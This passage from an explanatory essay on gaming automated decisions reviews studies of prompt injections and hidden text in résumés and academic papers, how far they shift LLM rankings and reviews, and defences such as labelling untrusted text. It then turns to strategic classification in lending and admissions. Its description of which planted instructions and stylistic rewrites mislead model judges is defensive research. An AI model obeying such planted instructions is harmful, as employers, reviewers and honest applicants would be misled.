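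### Why surveys give much higher figures

Other sources report rates far above 1%. Fortune (2025) reported that 41% of American job seekers admitted to using prompt injections or hidden text to get past AI filters. The figure comes from the hiring-software company Greenhouse, whose survey covered more than 4,100 job seekers, recruiters and hiring managers in four countries (*An AI Trust Crisis*, 2025).

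The survey counts people, while the hireEZ study counts documents. Someone who hid text once in a long job search is part of the 41%, but most of that person's résumés are clean. If 41% of job seekers each hid text in one of every 40 applications, about 1% of all résumés would contain it. Some respondents may also have counted ordinary keyword tailoring, which a hidden-text detector would not find.

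Neither explanation applies to the figure from the staffing company ManpowerGroup, which also counts documents. The Interview Guys' *41% of Job Seekers Are Hiding Secret Text in Their Resumes*, citing the New York Times, puts that figure at about 100,000 résumés a year, or 10% of those the company scans with AI. ManpowerGroup may be counting all hidden text, including leftovers from templates. But the rules in hireEZ's first detector flagged only about 2% of résumés, even before the language model removed the accidental cases, so a broader definition probably explains only part of the gap. The two companies may also see different applicants or scan different selections of résumés.

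Applicants can submit a résumé with hidden text without intending to manipulate the model. One of the hireEZ researchers told Kingery that some may have used a template without knowing what it contained.

### Does it change the ranking?

Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the hidden text worked, because they didn't want to interfere with real hiring. Baxi, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026), using invented applicants for an IT support job. In each round, a language model ranked ten résumés that followed the same template. The researchers added one of two sentences to a résumé, neither of which mentioned a new qualification. One praised the candidate, and the other told the model to rank the candidate above everyone else.

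In one kind of pool, all ten candidates had five years of experience. In the other, five had five years and five had ten. The table gives the average number of places a résumé gained when it was the only one with an added sentence:

| Model and added sentence | Equal pool | Mixed pool, 5 years | Mixed pool, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, instruction | 4.1 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
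| GPT-4o-mini, praise | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, instruction | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.0 |

A résumé that starts at a random place among ten can rise at most 4.5 places on average, so with DeepSeek-V3.2 either sentence moved a résumé in the equal pool close to the top. In the mixed pool, if the model would otherwise rank the five more experienced candidates first, a less experienced one starts in eighth place on average and can rise at most seven places. Such candidates rose 6.5 places with the instruction, so one sentence roughly cancelled a difference of five years' experience.

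With GPT-4o-mini, the instruction improved a résumé's rank in 60% of rounds in the equal pool, compared with 7% for praise. This is further evidence that persuasion and instruction exploit different weaknesses. With DeepSeek-V3.2, both had success rates of about 85%.

The advantage shrank as more candidates used the same sentence. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in the equal pool, the advantage had almost vanished once about 80% of the résumés contained the sentence. Some of the decline is arithmetic, because only one candidate can rank first. Even if the sentence always put its users ahead of everyone else, their average gain would fall from 4.5 places with one user to one place with eight and none with all ten. The sentence would then no longer distinguish anyone, as when every borrower makes the same change to a card balance.

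Baxi and colleagues conclude that screening is most vulnerable when few candidates manipulate it. About one real résumé in a hundred contains hidden text, far below the share at which the advantage disappears. The advantage also shrinks with crowding only when candidates are ranked against each other. A lender that approves every letter rated 8 or higher has no fixed number of places to fill, so an instruction that works for the first applicant would work equally well for the thousandth.

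The experiment covers one job and pools of ten, with years of experience as the only sign of quality. It tests whether a sentence helps once it reaches the model, but a real system might remove the sentence first.

### Newer models

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and is unusually easy to mislead. *INFUSE* (2026) measured how often instructions planted in outside material took over AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. The attacks succeeded in 33.8% of cases with GPT-4o-mini, compared with an average of 19.6% across the models tested and 8.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Although Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted most attacks, its task completion score still fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when the material contained planted instructions.

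Older models were also poor at resisting instructions when judging text, which is a narrower task than acting as an agent. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as judges succeeded 25% to 46% of the time, depending on the method.

Subramanian's November 2026 test included much newer models. The note to the evaluator reversed 0.4% of Claude Opus 5.5's correct verdicts, 2.3% of Claude Haiku 5.5's, and between 1.1% and 2.3% of GPT-5.6's, depending on whether GPT-5.6 reasoned before answering. The attacks differ from those on GPT-4, so the figures don't measure progress exactly, but they suggest that simple instructions now rarely work on leading models. The models compared answers to questions, not résumés, and nobody adapted the note to defeat a particular model.

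Small models are still vulnerable. The same note reversed 77.3% of Qwen3.5-4B's correct verdicts, and between 16.7% and 49.0% for each of nine of the 14 decision models. An employer with 100,000 résumés has good reason to choose a small, cheap model, so the systems in use may be easier to manipulate than the best ones available. The five decision models that resisted the note were all among the seven most accurate, but those seven also included Mercury-Decide, the most vulnerable of the 14. Subramanian therefore advises measuring a decision model's resistance before using it on text that users have written.

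### Hidden instructions in academic papers

Hidden instructions to language models also turned up in scientific papers in July 2025. *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report of 17 such papers, most of them in computer science, with lead authors from 14 institutions in several countries. The instructions were one to three sentences long and asked the model to review the paper favourably or not to mention its weaknesses. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an audit from the same month that found 18 such papers. It also cites controlled studies which found that hidden instructions can raise the ratings that language models give and reduce the number of weaknesses they report.

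According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, some of the authors apparently argued that the instruction could affect only reviewers who were breaking the rules, because publishers forbid reviewers to give papers to a language model. If a reviewer does break the rules, some of the blame shifts to the evaluator, as Laufer and colleagues argued about unfair tests. But an author who only wanted to expose such reviewers could have planted a harmless marker that would show up in the review. A request for praise also benefits the author at the expense of others competing for the same places.

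*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that such tampering is often detectable, and that journals and conferences can prohibit it, inspect documents for it and impose sanctions. They can also build safeguards into the review process. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) describes a system that removes known kinds of hidden text, tells its models to treat the manuscript only as data, and sends any suspected attempt to an editor. The editor can then judge whether the text is an attack, an accident or part of the research, as it might be in a paper about prompt injection.

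### Persuasion by style

A ban on hidden instructions doesn't stop authors from writing in whatever way a model rates highly. Li and colleagues rewrote only the abstracts of papers, which made up about 3.5% of the text. In each round, a language model produced four versions of an abstract, a reviewing model rated the paper six times with each version, and the best version became the starting point for the next round. After five rounds, the researchers compared eight new reviews of the revised paper with eight reviews of the original.

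They tried this on 80 papers that conferences had rejected, in three ways: keeping the meaning the same, writing a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating its claims. When they took the best of the three, the rating rose by a statistically significant amount for about 38% of the papers. The average rise for those papers was 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. The process took about five minutes and cost about a dollar.

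Luck accounts for some of these successes. If rewriting had no effect, each approach would still pass the test up to 5% of the time, and at least one of the three would pass up to about 14% of the time. That is well below 38%, so most of the effect is probably real. The 1.31 and 0.88 points are averages over the successes alone, so an author who tried this could expect less.

Writing a fresh abstract from a summary worked best, better than exaggeration. It is also the hardest approach to object to, because authors rewrite abstracts all the time. The new abstracts often worked on other reviewing models too, so an author doesn't need to know which one a conference uses. Scores for soundness rose along with the overall rating. A clearer abstract might justify a better mark for presentation, but not for soundness, because the experiments in the papers were exactly the same.

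Style also affects models that resist instructions. One of Subramanian's benchmarks includes pairs in which the worse answer is more elaborate. On these pairs, GPT-5.6 without reasoning lost 11.3 percentage points of accuracy, and most of the decision models lost between 15.0 and 33.1 points. A note to the evaluator had reversed only 2.3% of GPT-5.6's correct verdicts. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that elaborate writing now misleads a good model more effectively than a command does.

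### Do models prefer text written by models?

If language models give higher ratings to text written by language models, an applicant can gain by having one write the letter, even if the model adds nothing. Baxi and colleagues cite earlier work that found this kind of self-preference in hiring systems, including research by Jiannan Xu, who also worked on the résumé-ranking study.

The results on abstracts fit this idea, because a model wrote the versions that scored higher. But Li and colleagues kept whichever version scored best, and a human writer who could test 20 drafts on the reviewing model might have done as well. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* mentions another study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI review scores by 0.45 points on average. That increase could be due to clearer writing rather than a bias toward machine-written prose.

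The same doubt applies to the high scores that a language model gave to AI-written proposals on Freelancer.com. Most of the points were for how well a proposal fit the job description, and a tool that reads the description will naturally write something that fits it. A clean test would compare human and machine versions that people judge equally good, without selecting them by the model's score.

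If the lender's model gives higher ratings to clear writing, help with writing can correct an undeservedly low rating for a creditworthy applicant who writes badly. But if it gives higher ratings to machine-written prose regardless of clarity, the rating partly measures who used a language model, and an applicant who wrote a clear letter unaided is rated lower for no good reason.

### Defences and how well they work

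The simplest defence is to tell the model which text comes from the applicant. Akdemir and Levy, in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, tested this for the job site Indeed, which had found hidden instructions in real résumés. They ran 1,200 experiments combining ten hostile texts, five OpenAI models from 2025 and 24 prompt setups. In each, the model rated how well a résumé met each of an employer's criteria. They counted an attack as successful if it significantly reduced the share of criteria for which the model found no evidence.

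Across all set-ups, the success rate ranged from 0.8% for o4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, to 52.1% for GPT-4.1 mini. Appeals to sympathy mostly worked less well than false claims of authority. With the best set-up for each model, no attack succeeded on four of the five models, including GPT-4.1 mini. The most effective set-up overall marked the résumé as untrusted and placed warnings directly before and after it, stating that it contained an attack. On the smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, two of the ten texts still worked.

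The attacks may have had some effect even where the success rate was zero. Each experiment covered only 485 ratings and used a strict standard of significance, so an attack that changed a handful of ratings would have counted as a failure. Akdemir and Levy didn't measure whether the warnings made the model worse at reading honest résumés.

Roy and colleagues tested similar defences on four open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, the models followed instructions in résumés up to about 96% of the time. Warning the model and marking off the résumé text brought this below 6% in the best cases. A warning alone was enough for GPT-OSS-120B, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept following the instructions even when the researchers marked the résumé text throughout.

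They also tested requests from inside the company, a real danger given what loan officers did at the European bank. Without rules about permissions, the models carried out 65% of unauthorised requests to waive a requirement and shortlist a candidate. When the prompt stated who had permission and marked off the user's text, the rate fell to about 1%. Three of the four models still carried out every request from an authorised administrator, which a defence that refused all such requests would have blocked.

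In all 93 cases where an attack reversed the model's decision, the model's stated reasons contained a new error or contradiction, compared with eight of the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same. An employer could therefore catch many successful attacks by checking the reasons against the résumé.

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tested two defences against instructions planted in résumés: filtering out suspicious passages, and placing the résumé in a separate, labelled section of the prompt. The test used 104 invented documents, 72 of which contained planted instructions. With filters alone, 16.7% of the attacks still worked, because some rephrased instructions got through. Labelling stopped every attack, even without filters. However, Barach used a simulated screener instead of a real language model. The simulation follows instructions anywhere except in the labelled section, so its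 design guaranteed the perfect result, as Barach acknowledges. The experiments by Roy and colleagues are a better guide to what labelling achieves.

Barach's filters detected 68 of the 72 planted instructions and raised no false alarms on the 32 clean documents. The four they missed were all rephrased instructions in plain view. A detector can look for hidden text whatever its wording, but an applicant who leaves an instruction visible risks a recruiter reading it. That risk protects an employer only if a person eventually opens the résumé.

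Automatically rejecting flagged résumés would punish some applicants for a detector's mistakes. About 280 of the 2,030 résumés flagged in the hireEZ study would be false alarms at the error rate found in the manual checks. Barach recommends sending flagged résumés to a person. Akdemir and Levy would rather make the attack fail than punish the applicant, who may be desperate or may have used a tool that added the text without permission. The threat of rejection also does little to deter applicants who expect to be rejected anyway.

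A lender can remove hidden padding and hidden instructions by giving the model only the text a person would see on the page. Applicants can still put the same false claims in plain view, and separating data from commands doesn't help with those, because the model is supposed to weigh them. If a letter mentions three years in the same job, the lender has to ask for payslips to check it.

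## Decision rules that expect people to respond

A lender can use payslips to catch a false claim about a job, but the refused applicant's card balance really was 20% of his limit on the day the card company reported it. Since he hasn't lied, the lender has to decide how much its rule should rely on things that people can change. It could drop those features, give them less weight, refit the rule as applicants adapt, predict their responses, or vary what it tests.

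A small model makes it possible to compare most of these remedies. Let y be the quality the lender wants to predict, with a variance of 1, and suppose that on clean data one feature equals y exactly. The lender's score is w times the feature, plus a constant. Applicants want a high score, and each adds wg to the feature, where g measures how easily that person can change it. (People respond like this if doubling a change quadruples what it costs them.) Suppose g also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to y. Apart from a constant, which the intercept can absorb, the lender's error for each applicant is

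y − w(y + wg) = (1 − w)y − w²g,

so its average squared error is (1 − w)² + w⁴.

### Dropping features or trusting them less

On clean data the best weight is 1, which gives no error. Once applicants respond to that weight, the average squared error rises to 1, the same as if the lender dropped the feature and gave everyone the same score. Any weight between 0 and 1 does better, and the best is about 0.59, with an error of 0.29.

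Dropping a feature saves applicants the effort of changing it, but it also discards the information the feature still carries. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, point out that this remedy treats the dropped features as effortless to change and all the others as impossible, whereas people can change most features with some effort. In their data on Kenyans' phone use, average battery level was one of the best predictors of a person's income or intelligence and also very easy to change. When they simulated dropping the most easily changed features, the predictions sometimes got worse because too little information remained.

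Giving the feature less weight works better, but the lender has to keep the weight low even when its own data favor a higher one. While it uses a weight of 0.59, a weight of 0.74 would better fit the applications it receives. If it switches to 0.74, its error falls from 0.29 to 0.26 at first, then rises to 0.37 once applicants notice. Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information*, describe the best policy as a flatter rule than the data seem to justify, which requires the decision-maker to commit to it. They think a search engine or a government that targets aid might be able to commit. This is harder in a competitive loan market, because each lender has a reason to use the data as fully as it can. They suggest that only government policy or collusion would bring the weights down there.

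Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) studies a partial solution to this problem, in which a credit bureau, for example, could combine the features into a single score and show lenders nothing else. Ball found that the most accurate score gives some features less weight than they seem to deserve, to discourage people from changing them, and gives others more weight so that the score stays right on average. Because lenders would see only the score, they couldn't put the missing weight back on a particular feature.

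### Retraining on new data

Companies usually deal with changing behaviour by periodically refitting their models to recent data. In the example, a lender that refits after applicants have responded to a weight of w gets a new weight of 1/(1 + w²). A weight that starts at 1 moves to 0.5, then to 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and eventually settles near 0.68.

Juan Perdomo and others studied such loops in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if using it changes the data it is supposed to predict. The weight of 0.68 is stable, like the stable models of Gamba and Hennesy's lender, because refitting it to the data people produce in response does not change it.

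A stable rule isn't necessarily a good one, because retraining compares weights on the same applications, as if nobody would react to a new weight. The best rule is the one with the lowest error after people have reacted. Retraining would therefore move the lender away from a weight of 0.59 even if it started there.

| Remedy | Weight | Average squared error in use |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weight from clean data | 1 | 1.00 |
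| Drop the feature | 0 | 1.00 |
| Retrain until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Fit the weight to expected responses | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Perdomo and others proved that retraining converges to a single stable rule if εβ/γ is less than 1. Here ε is how far the data shift for each unit of change in the rule, β is how quickly the slope of the loss function changes with the data or the rule, and γ is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable rule by at most εβ/γ. They also proved that a stable rule lies within 2Lε/γ of the best one, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. So retraining is most reliable when people respond weakly to the rule, which is also when their responses can harm the lender least.

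When people respond strongly, retraining may never settle. If g has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the lender's weight ends up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13. Whenever the lender adopts 0.87, its error on the latest applications is 0.13. Then applicants respond and the error rises to 5.2, about five times what it would be if the lender ignored the feature. In this example, retraining settles only if the standard deviation of g is below 2.

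In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, a later version of their paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) simulated a case with three features, choosing numbers that would make manipulation very damaging. The first rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on clean data and about 4,200 in use. After 1,000 rounds of retraining, the error in use still swung between roughly 1,100 and 8,400. A rule fitted to account for people's expected responses had an error of about 7 both in training and in use.

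Even where retraining works, each round relies on data from bad decisions. In a simulation based on the Kenyan data, Björkegren and colleagues found that retraining came close to the strategy-robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. When predicting intelligence, the model ended up less accurate than if it had never been retrained. The lender needs twelve months to see who defaults, so four rounds would take at least four years.

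### Fitting the rule to the responses

To find the weight of 0.59 directly, the lender needs to know how applicants will respond. An applicant who loses cm²/2 by changing a feature by m will add w/c. A standard fitting method chooses a and w to make the average of

(y − a − wx)²

as small as possible on clean data. A strategy-robust method instead minimises the average of

(y − a − w(x + w/c))²,

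which is the error the lender can expect after people have responded. With several features, the computer does the same calculation with a cost for each feature and each person.

If c is the same for everyone, only the intercept has to change. If c varies for reasons unrelated to y, the method usually lowers the weight. It can raise the weight if the people the lender wants find the change easier than others do.

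Björkegren and colleagues give an invented example with a decision tree, a rule that sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions. A standard tree uses a feature that seems useful in data from before people respond to the rule. But people who should be rejected can easily change that feature, so the tree classifies only 18% of people correctly once they respond. A strategy-robust tree uses another feature, which seems useless in the original data but which people who should be accepted can easily change, and it classifies everyone correctly.

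All of this depends on knowing c, which lenders usually don't. But mistakes about c may be tolerable. In another simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, the strategy-robust rule had an error in use of 1.9 with the correct costs, and 10.8 when they doubled the estimated costs and ignored how changing one feature affects the cost of changing another. The standard rule's error was nearly 4,000.

### A phone app in Kenya

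Around 2018, some 27% of Kenyan adults had a small loan outstanding from an app that scored them on how they used their phones. Borrowers know that how they use their phones affects their scores, and some exploit this. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a man who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

The researchers worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to build an app like the lenders' apps. It ran in the background and recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts, the apps people opened and how they charged the battery. The study enrolled 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to the app's predictions. The average weekly payment was similar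 to a typical loan from such an app, about $4.80.

In some weeks participants received a flat payment whatever they did, so the researchers could record their behaviour without an incentive to change it. In other weeks the app offered each person a reward for one randomly chosen behaviour, at a randomly chosen rate. For example, one person might earn 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, while another might lose a few shillings from a base payment for each call received during working hours. Because the offers were random, differences in behaviour between the groups showed how strongly people responded to each reward.

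Each extra cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week. Each extra cent per person called during working hours led them to call only half a person more. From such responses the researchers estimated c for each behaviour, in cents:

| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra actions a week for a reward of 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
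| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Receiving texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

The pattern makes sense, since texts are cheap to send and people can't receive a call unless someone else makes one. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th, and people who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9% easier than others. Behaviours that were easy to change on average also varied most in how easy each person found them to change, which makes them especially unreliable once someone rewards them.

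### Rewards for seeming rich

In the last part of the experiment, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it predicted that they were a certain type of person, such as a high earner or a high scorer on an intelligence test. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a standard or a strategy-robust rule. They also randomly chose whether the person saw only the offer or also the full formula, with a calculator showing how much each behaviour would earn.

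To keep the formulas understandable, they allowed at most three features in each. These are the two formulas for income, in US cents:

| Behaviour | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each call made | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Each text sent | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Each text received | +0.07 | 0 |
| Each evening text, sent or received | 0 | −0.12 |

The strategy-robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, which are fairly hard to change, and cut the weight on sending texts by nearly three-quarters. People who saw only the offer didn't change their behaviour in any clear direction. People who saw the standard formula made about 14 more calls a week and seem to have sent fewer texts, though the drop in texts could easily be due to chance.

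The researchers measured each rule by its typical error, the gap between what the app paid people and what it would have paid if it had known their true income or intelligence. For income, when people could not see the formula, the typical error was $3.55 for the standard rule and $3.53 for the strategy-robust one. When people could see it, the errors were $3.68 and $3.48. Each of these last two figures has a standard error of about $0.20, so chance could explain the difference between them.

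The evidence is stronger when the researchers combine everything they asked the app to predict. In the July 2023 version of the paper, disclosing the formula reduced the performance of standard rules by 17% and of strategy-robust rules by 6%. After disclosure, the strategy-robust rules performed 12% better than the standard ones. For income and intelligence alone, disclosure reduced the performance of the standard rules by only 3% and of the strategy-robust rules hardly at all.

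*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an early version of the paper, put these losses at 23% for standard rules and about 8% for strategy-robust ones. Björkegren and colleagues now put them at 23% and 9.3%, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. The main finding, that strategy-robust rules lose less than half as much as standard ones, has held in every version.

The experiment probably overstates the advantage of strategy-robust rules for a typical outcome. According to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), the researchers preferred outcomes for which the standard and strategy-robust rules differed enough to compare, a criterion they had not listed in their original plan. They also dropped some weeks from the main analysis because of technical failures, including a week when the server lost several days of data. The strategy-robust rules still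 did better when the researchers put back the weeks they could recover.

Another limitation is that phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income. If the app had ignored the phone data and paid everyone the same average amount, its typical error would have been roughly $3.60, so the standard rule may have been less accurate than a flat payment once people could see it. A lender with more predictive features could lose more from manipulation, but would also have more reason to keep using them.

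The experiment took months, and a lender may not be able to run one, so the researchers also tried asking 171 people, including academics and online survey workers, how Kenyans would respond to various rewards. The guesses correlated only weakly (0.30) with the measured costs. Even so, in a simulation for income, a strategy-robust rule based on the guesses had an expected error of $3.64 when the rule was public, compared with $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for a rule based on the measured costs. For intelligence, using the guesses made no real difference.

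### When the rule changes the costs

The rule itself can also make an estimate of c out of date. If several lenders start rewarding low card balances, a company might offer week-long loans to pay down cards, and applicants would no longer need a brother with spare cash. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives a real example from American universities. When many stopped requiring standardised test scores during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell, while families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities.

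In one model, a university sets an admission rule this year and another next year. It knows how hard it is for this year's applicants to change each part of their applications. It doesn't know how hard it will be for next year's applicants, but the range of possibilities depends on how much weight the university gives each part now. The university chooses this year's weights to keep its errors low over both years, assuming the worst case in that range.

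In experiments that used real admissions statistics but simulated applicants, this university accepted slightly worse decisions in the first year but made fewer errors overall. Part of the gain came from being prepared for manipulation to be easier or harder. The rest came from the first year's weights, which made manipulation harder in the second year. A university would need good data on how past changes in its rule had affected the difficulty of manipulation, which few institutions are likely to have.

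### Testing at random

A decision-maker that can't test everything can choose at random what to test. Suppose an applicant's letter makes ten claims and the lender can check only two. If it always checks the same two, applicants will soon learn that they can invent the other eight. If it picks two at random, it has a 53% chance of catching at least one false claim in a letter that contains three, with no extra work.

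Björkegren and colleagues note that randomness also discourages people who dislike risk, because they have to spend effort or money on a change that may bring them nothing. But they object that randomness undermines a main purpose of transparency, which is to let people know how an institution judges them. This objection is weaker when the lender publishes the full list of things it might check and the chance of checking each, because applicants then know the rule even though they can't predict which things will be checked.

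The same idea applies to companies that develop AI models and are judged by benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in a paper also called *Strategic Evaluation*, model a benchmark designer who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, while the developer may know others. If the designer publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. If the designer scores models on a task drawn at random from a private set, the developer does best by improving at every task it thinks might come up, including some the designer has never thought of. This works better when the developer's beliefs match what society needs. Scoring models on a single task also makes rankings noisy. Using k tasks reduces the variance of the score to about 1/k of its single-task value, but reveals more tasks in each round. With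 400 possible tasks and ten revealed per round, the proven upper bound on the harm from leaks reaches half its maximum after 40 rounds. The designer can counteract this by continually finding and filling gaps in the test. In simulations based on an existing benchmark, the worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely updating them, which Truong and colleagues say is common practice. They acknowledge that private tests are harder for the public to audit.

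### Who pays for a robust rule

So far, success has meant the decision-maker's accuracy. In the threshold example, setting the threshold at 0.7 produced no errors, but the good borrowers who started below it spent 0.5 on average, half of what the loan was worth to them.

Smitha Milli and others gave this expense a name in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019). The social burden of a rule is the average amount that people who deserve approval have to spend to get it. In the example, these are the people who would repay:

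| Threshold | Applicants the lender misjudges | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0.20 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the people who spend money on raising their scores are those who will default, whereas with a cutoff of 0.7 they are all people who will repay. Milli and others proved more generally that, in models of this kind, a decision-maker can gain accuracy by anticipating manipulation only by increasing the social burden.

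Social burden doesn't include what good borrowers pay for other people's defaults. Suppose the loan is worth 300 to each applicant and each default costs the lender 450. At a threshold of 0.7, the average good borrower spends 60 on raising their score. At 0.5, there are 20 defaults for every 50 good borrowers, which costs the lender 180 per good borrower. If the lender recovered this through higher interest, good borrowers might well prefer the 0.7 threshold on average. But those who start just above 0.5 would spend nearly 300 to reach it, while those already above 0.7 would spend nothing.

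A decision-maker can also include applicants' costs when it fits its rule. Björkegren and colleagues calculated the effect this would have had on their income formula. With the heaviest weight they tried on applicants' costs, the reward for each call fell from 0.50 to 0.18 cents, which would have given people much less reason to make calls they didn't need. The expected error rose only from $3.59 to $3.61. The loss of accuracy was small partly because the phone data predicted little in the first place, and a lender with informative features would lose more.

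### Groups with unequal costs

The burden is harder to defend when some people can meet the rule more easily than others for reasons unrelated to the target. Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan studied this in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2019). Suppose applicants in group A pay 5d to raise their scores by d, as before, while those in group B pay 10d because they have no relatives with spare cash. Group A can then raise their scores by up to 0.2 and group B by up to 0.1, so the right threshold is 0.7 for group A and 0.6 for group B.

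If the lender has to use one threshold for both groups and group A is larger, it makes the fewest mistakes at 0.7. It then refuses everyone in group B with a true score between 0.5 and 0.6, all of whom would have repaid. If group B is larger, the lender chooses 0.6 and approves people in group A with true scores between 0.4 and 0.5, who will default. A threshold between 0.6 and 0.7 produces some of both mistakes. At any threshold from 0.6 to 0.7, every mistake either helps someone in group A or hurts someone in group B. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan proved that this pattern holds more generally.

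They also found that helping the disadvantaged group can backfire. Suppose group B is larger, the lender sets its threshold at 0.6, and a subsidy then halves group B's costs. Borrowers in both groups can now raise their scores by up to 0.2, so the lender raises the threshold to 0.7 and makes no mistakes. A borrower in group B with a true score of 0.55 used to spend 0.5 to qualify and now spends 0.75. One with a true score of 0.65 used to spend nothing and now spends 0.25. Group A loses too, since its good borrowers must raise their scores further, and only the lender is better off. The subsidy would have helped group B if the lender had kept its threshold at 0.6.

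The lender could avoid all of these mistakes by setting a separate threshold for each group, which earlier researchers have proposed as a way to even out the burden. But it would have to know which group each applicant belongs to, and discrimination law may forbid treating groups differently. Applicants in group A would also object that they need a higher score for the same loan.

Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, study unfairness between people who are nearly alike. At a threshold of 0.7, someone with a true score of 0.501 spends almost the full value of the loan and gets it, while someone at 0.499 spends nothing and is refused. They define a rule as fair if the difference between two people's chances of approval, or between their expected spending, is at most a fixed multiple of the difference between their records. They proved that no fixed threshold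 that turns some people away can meet this standard, because both quantities jump at one point.

Their solution is to draw the threshold at random from a range, with a limit on how likely any small part of the range can be. Linear programming, a standard and fast method, can find the most accurate distribution within that limit. If the lender in the example draws its threshold evenly between 0.6 and 0.8, the chance of getting a loan rises gradually from zero for applicants at 0.4 to 100% at 0.6. The applicants at 0.499 and 0.501 then have chances of 49.5% and 50.5%. With this rule, the lender misjudges 5% of applicants instead of none. Zuo and Khalili show that the lender could also require equal approval rates for different groups by adding a condition to the same calculation.

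This kind of fairness exists only before the lender draws a threshold. Two applicants with identical records can get different answers if the lender draws 0.62 for one and 0.78 for the other. In the model, applicants respond after the lender draws the threshold. If they had to pay down their credit cards before the draw, some would spend the money and then be refused.
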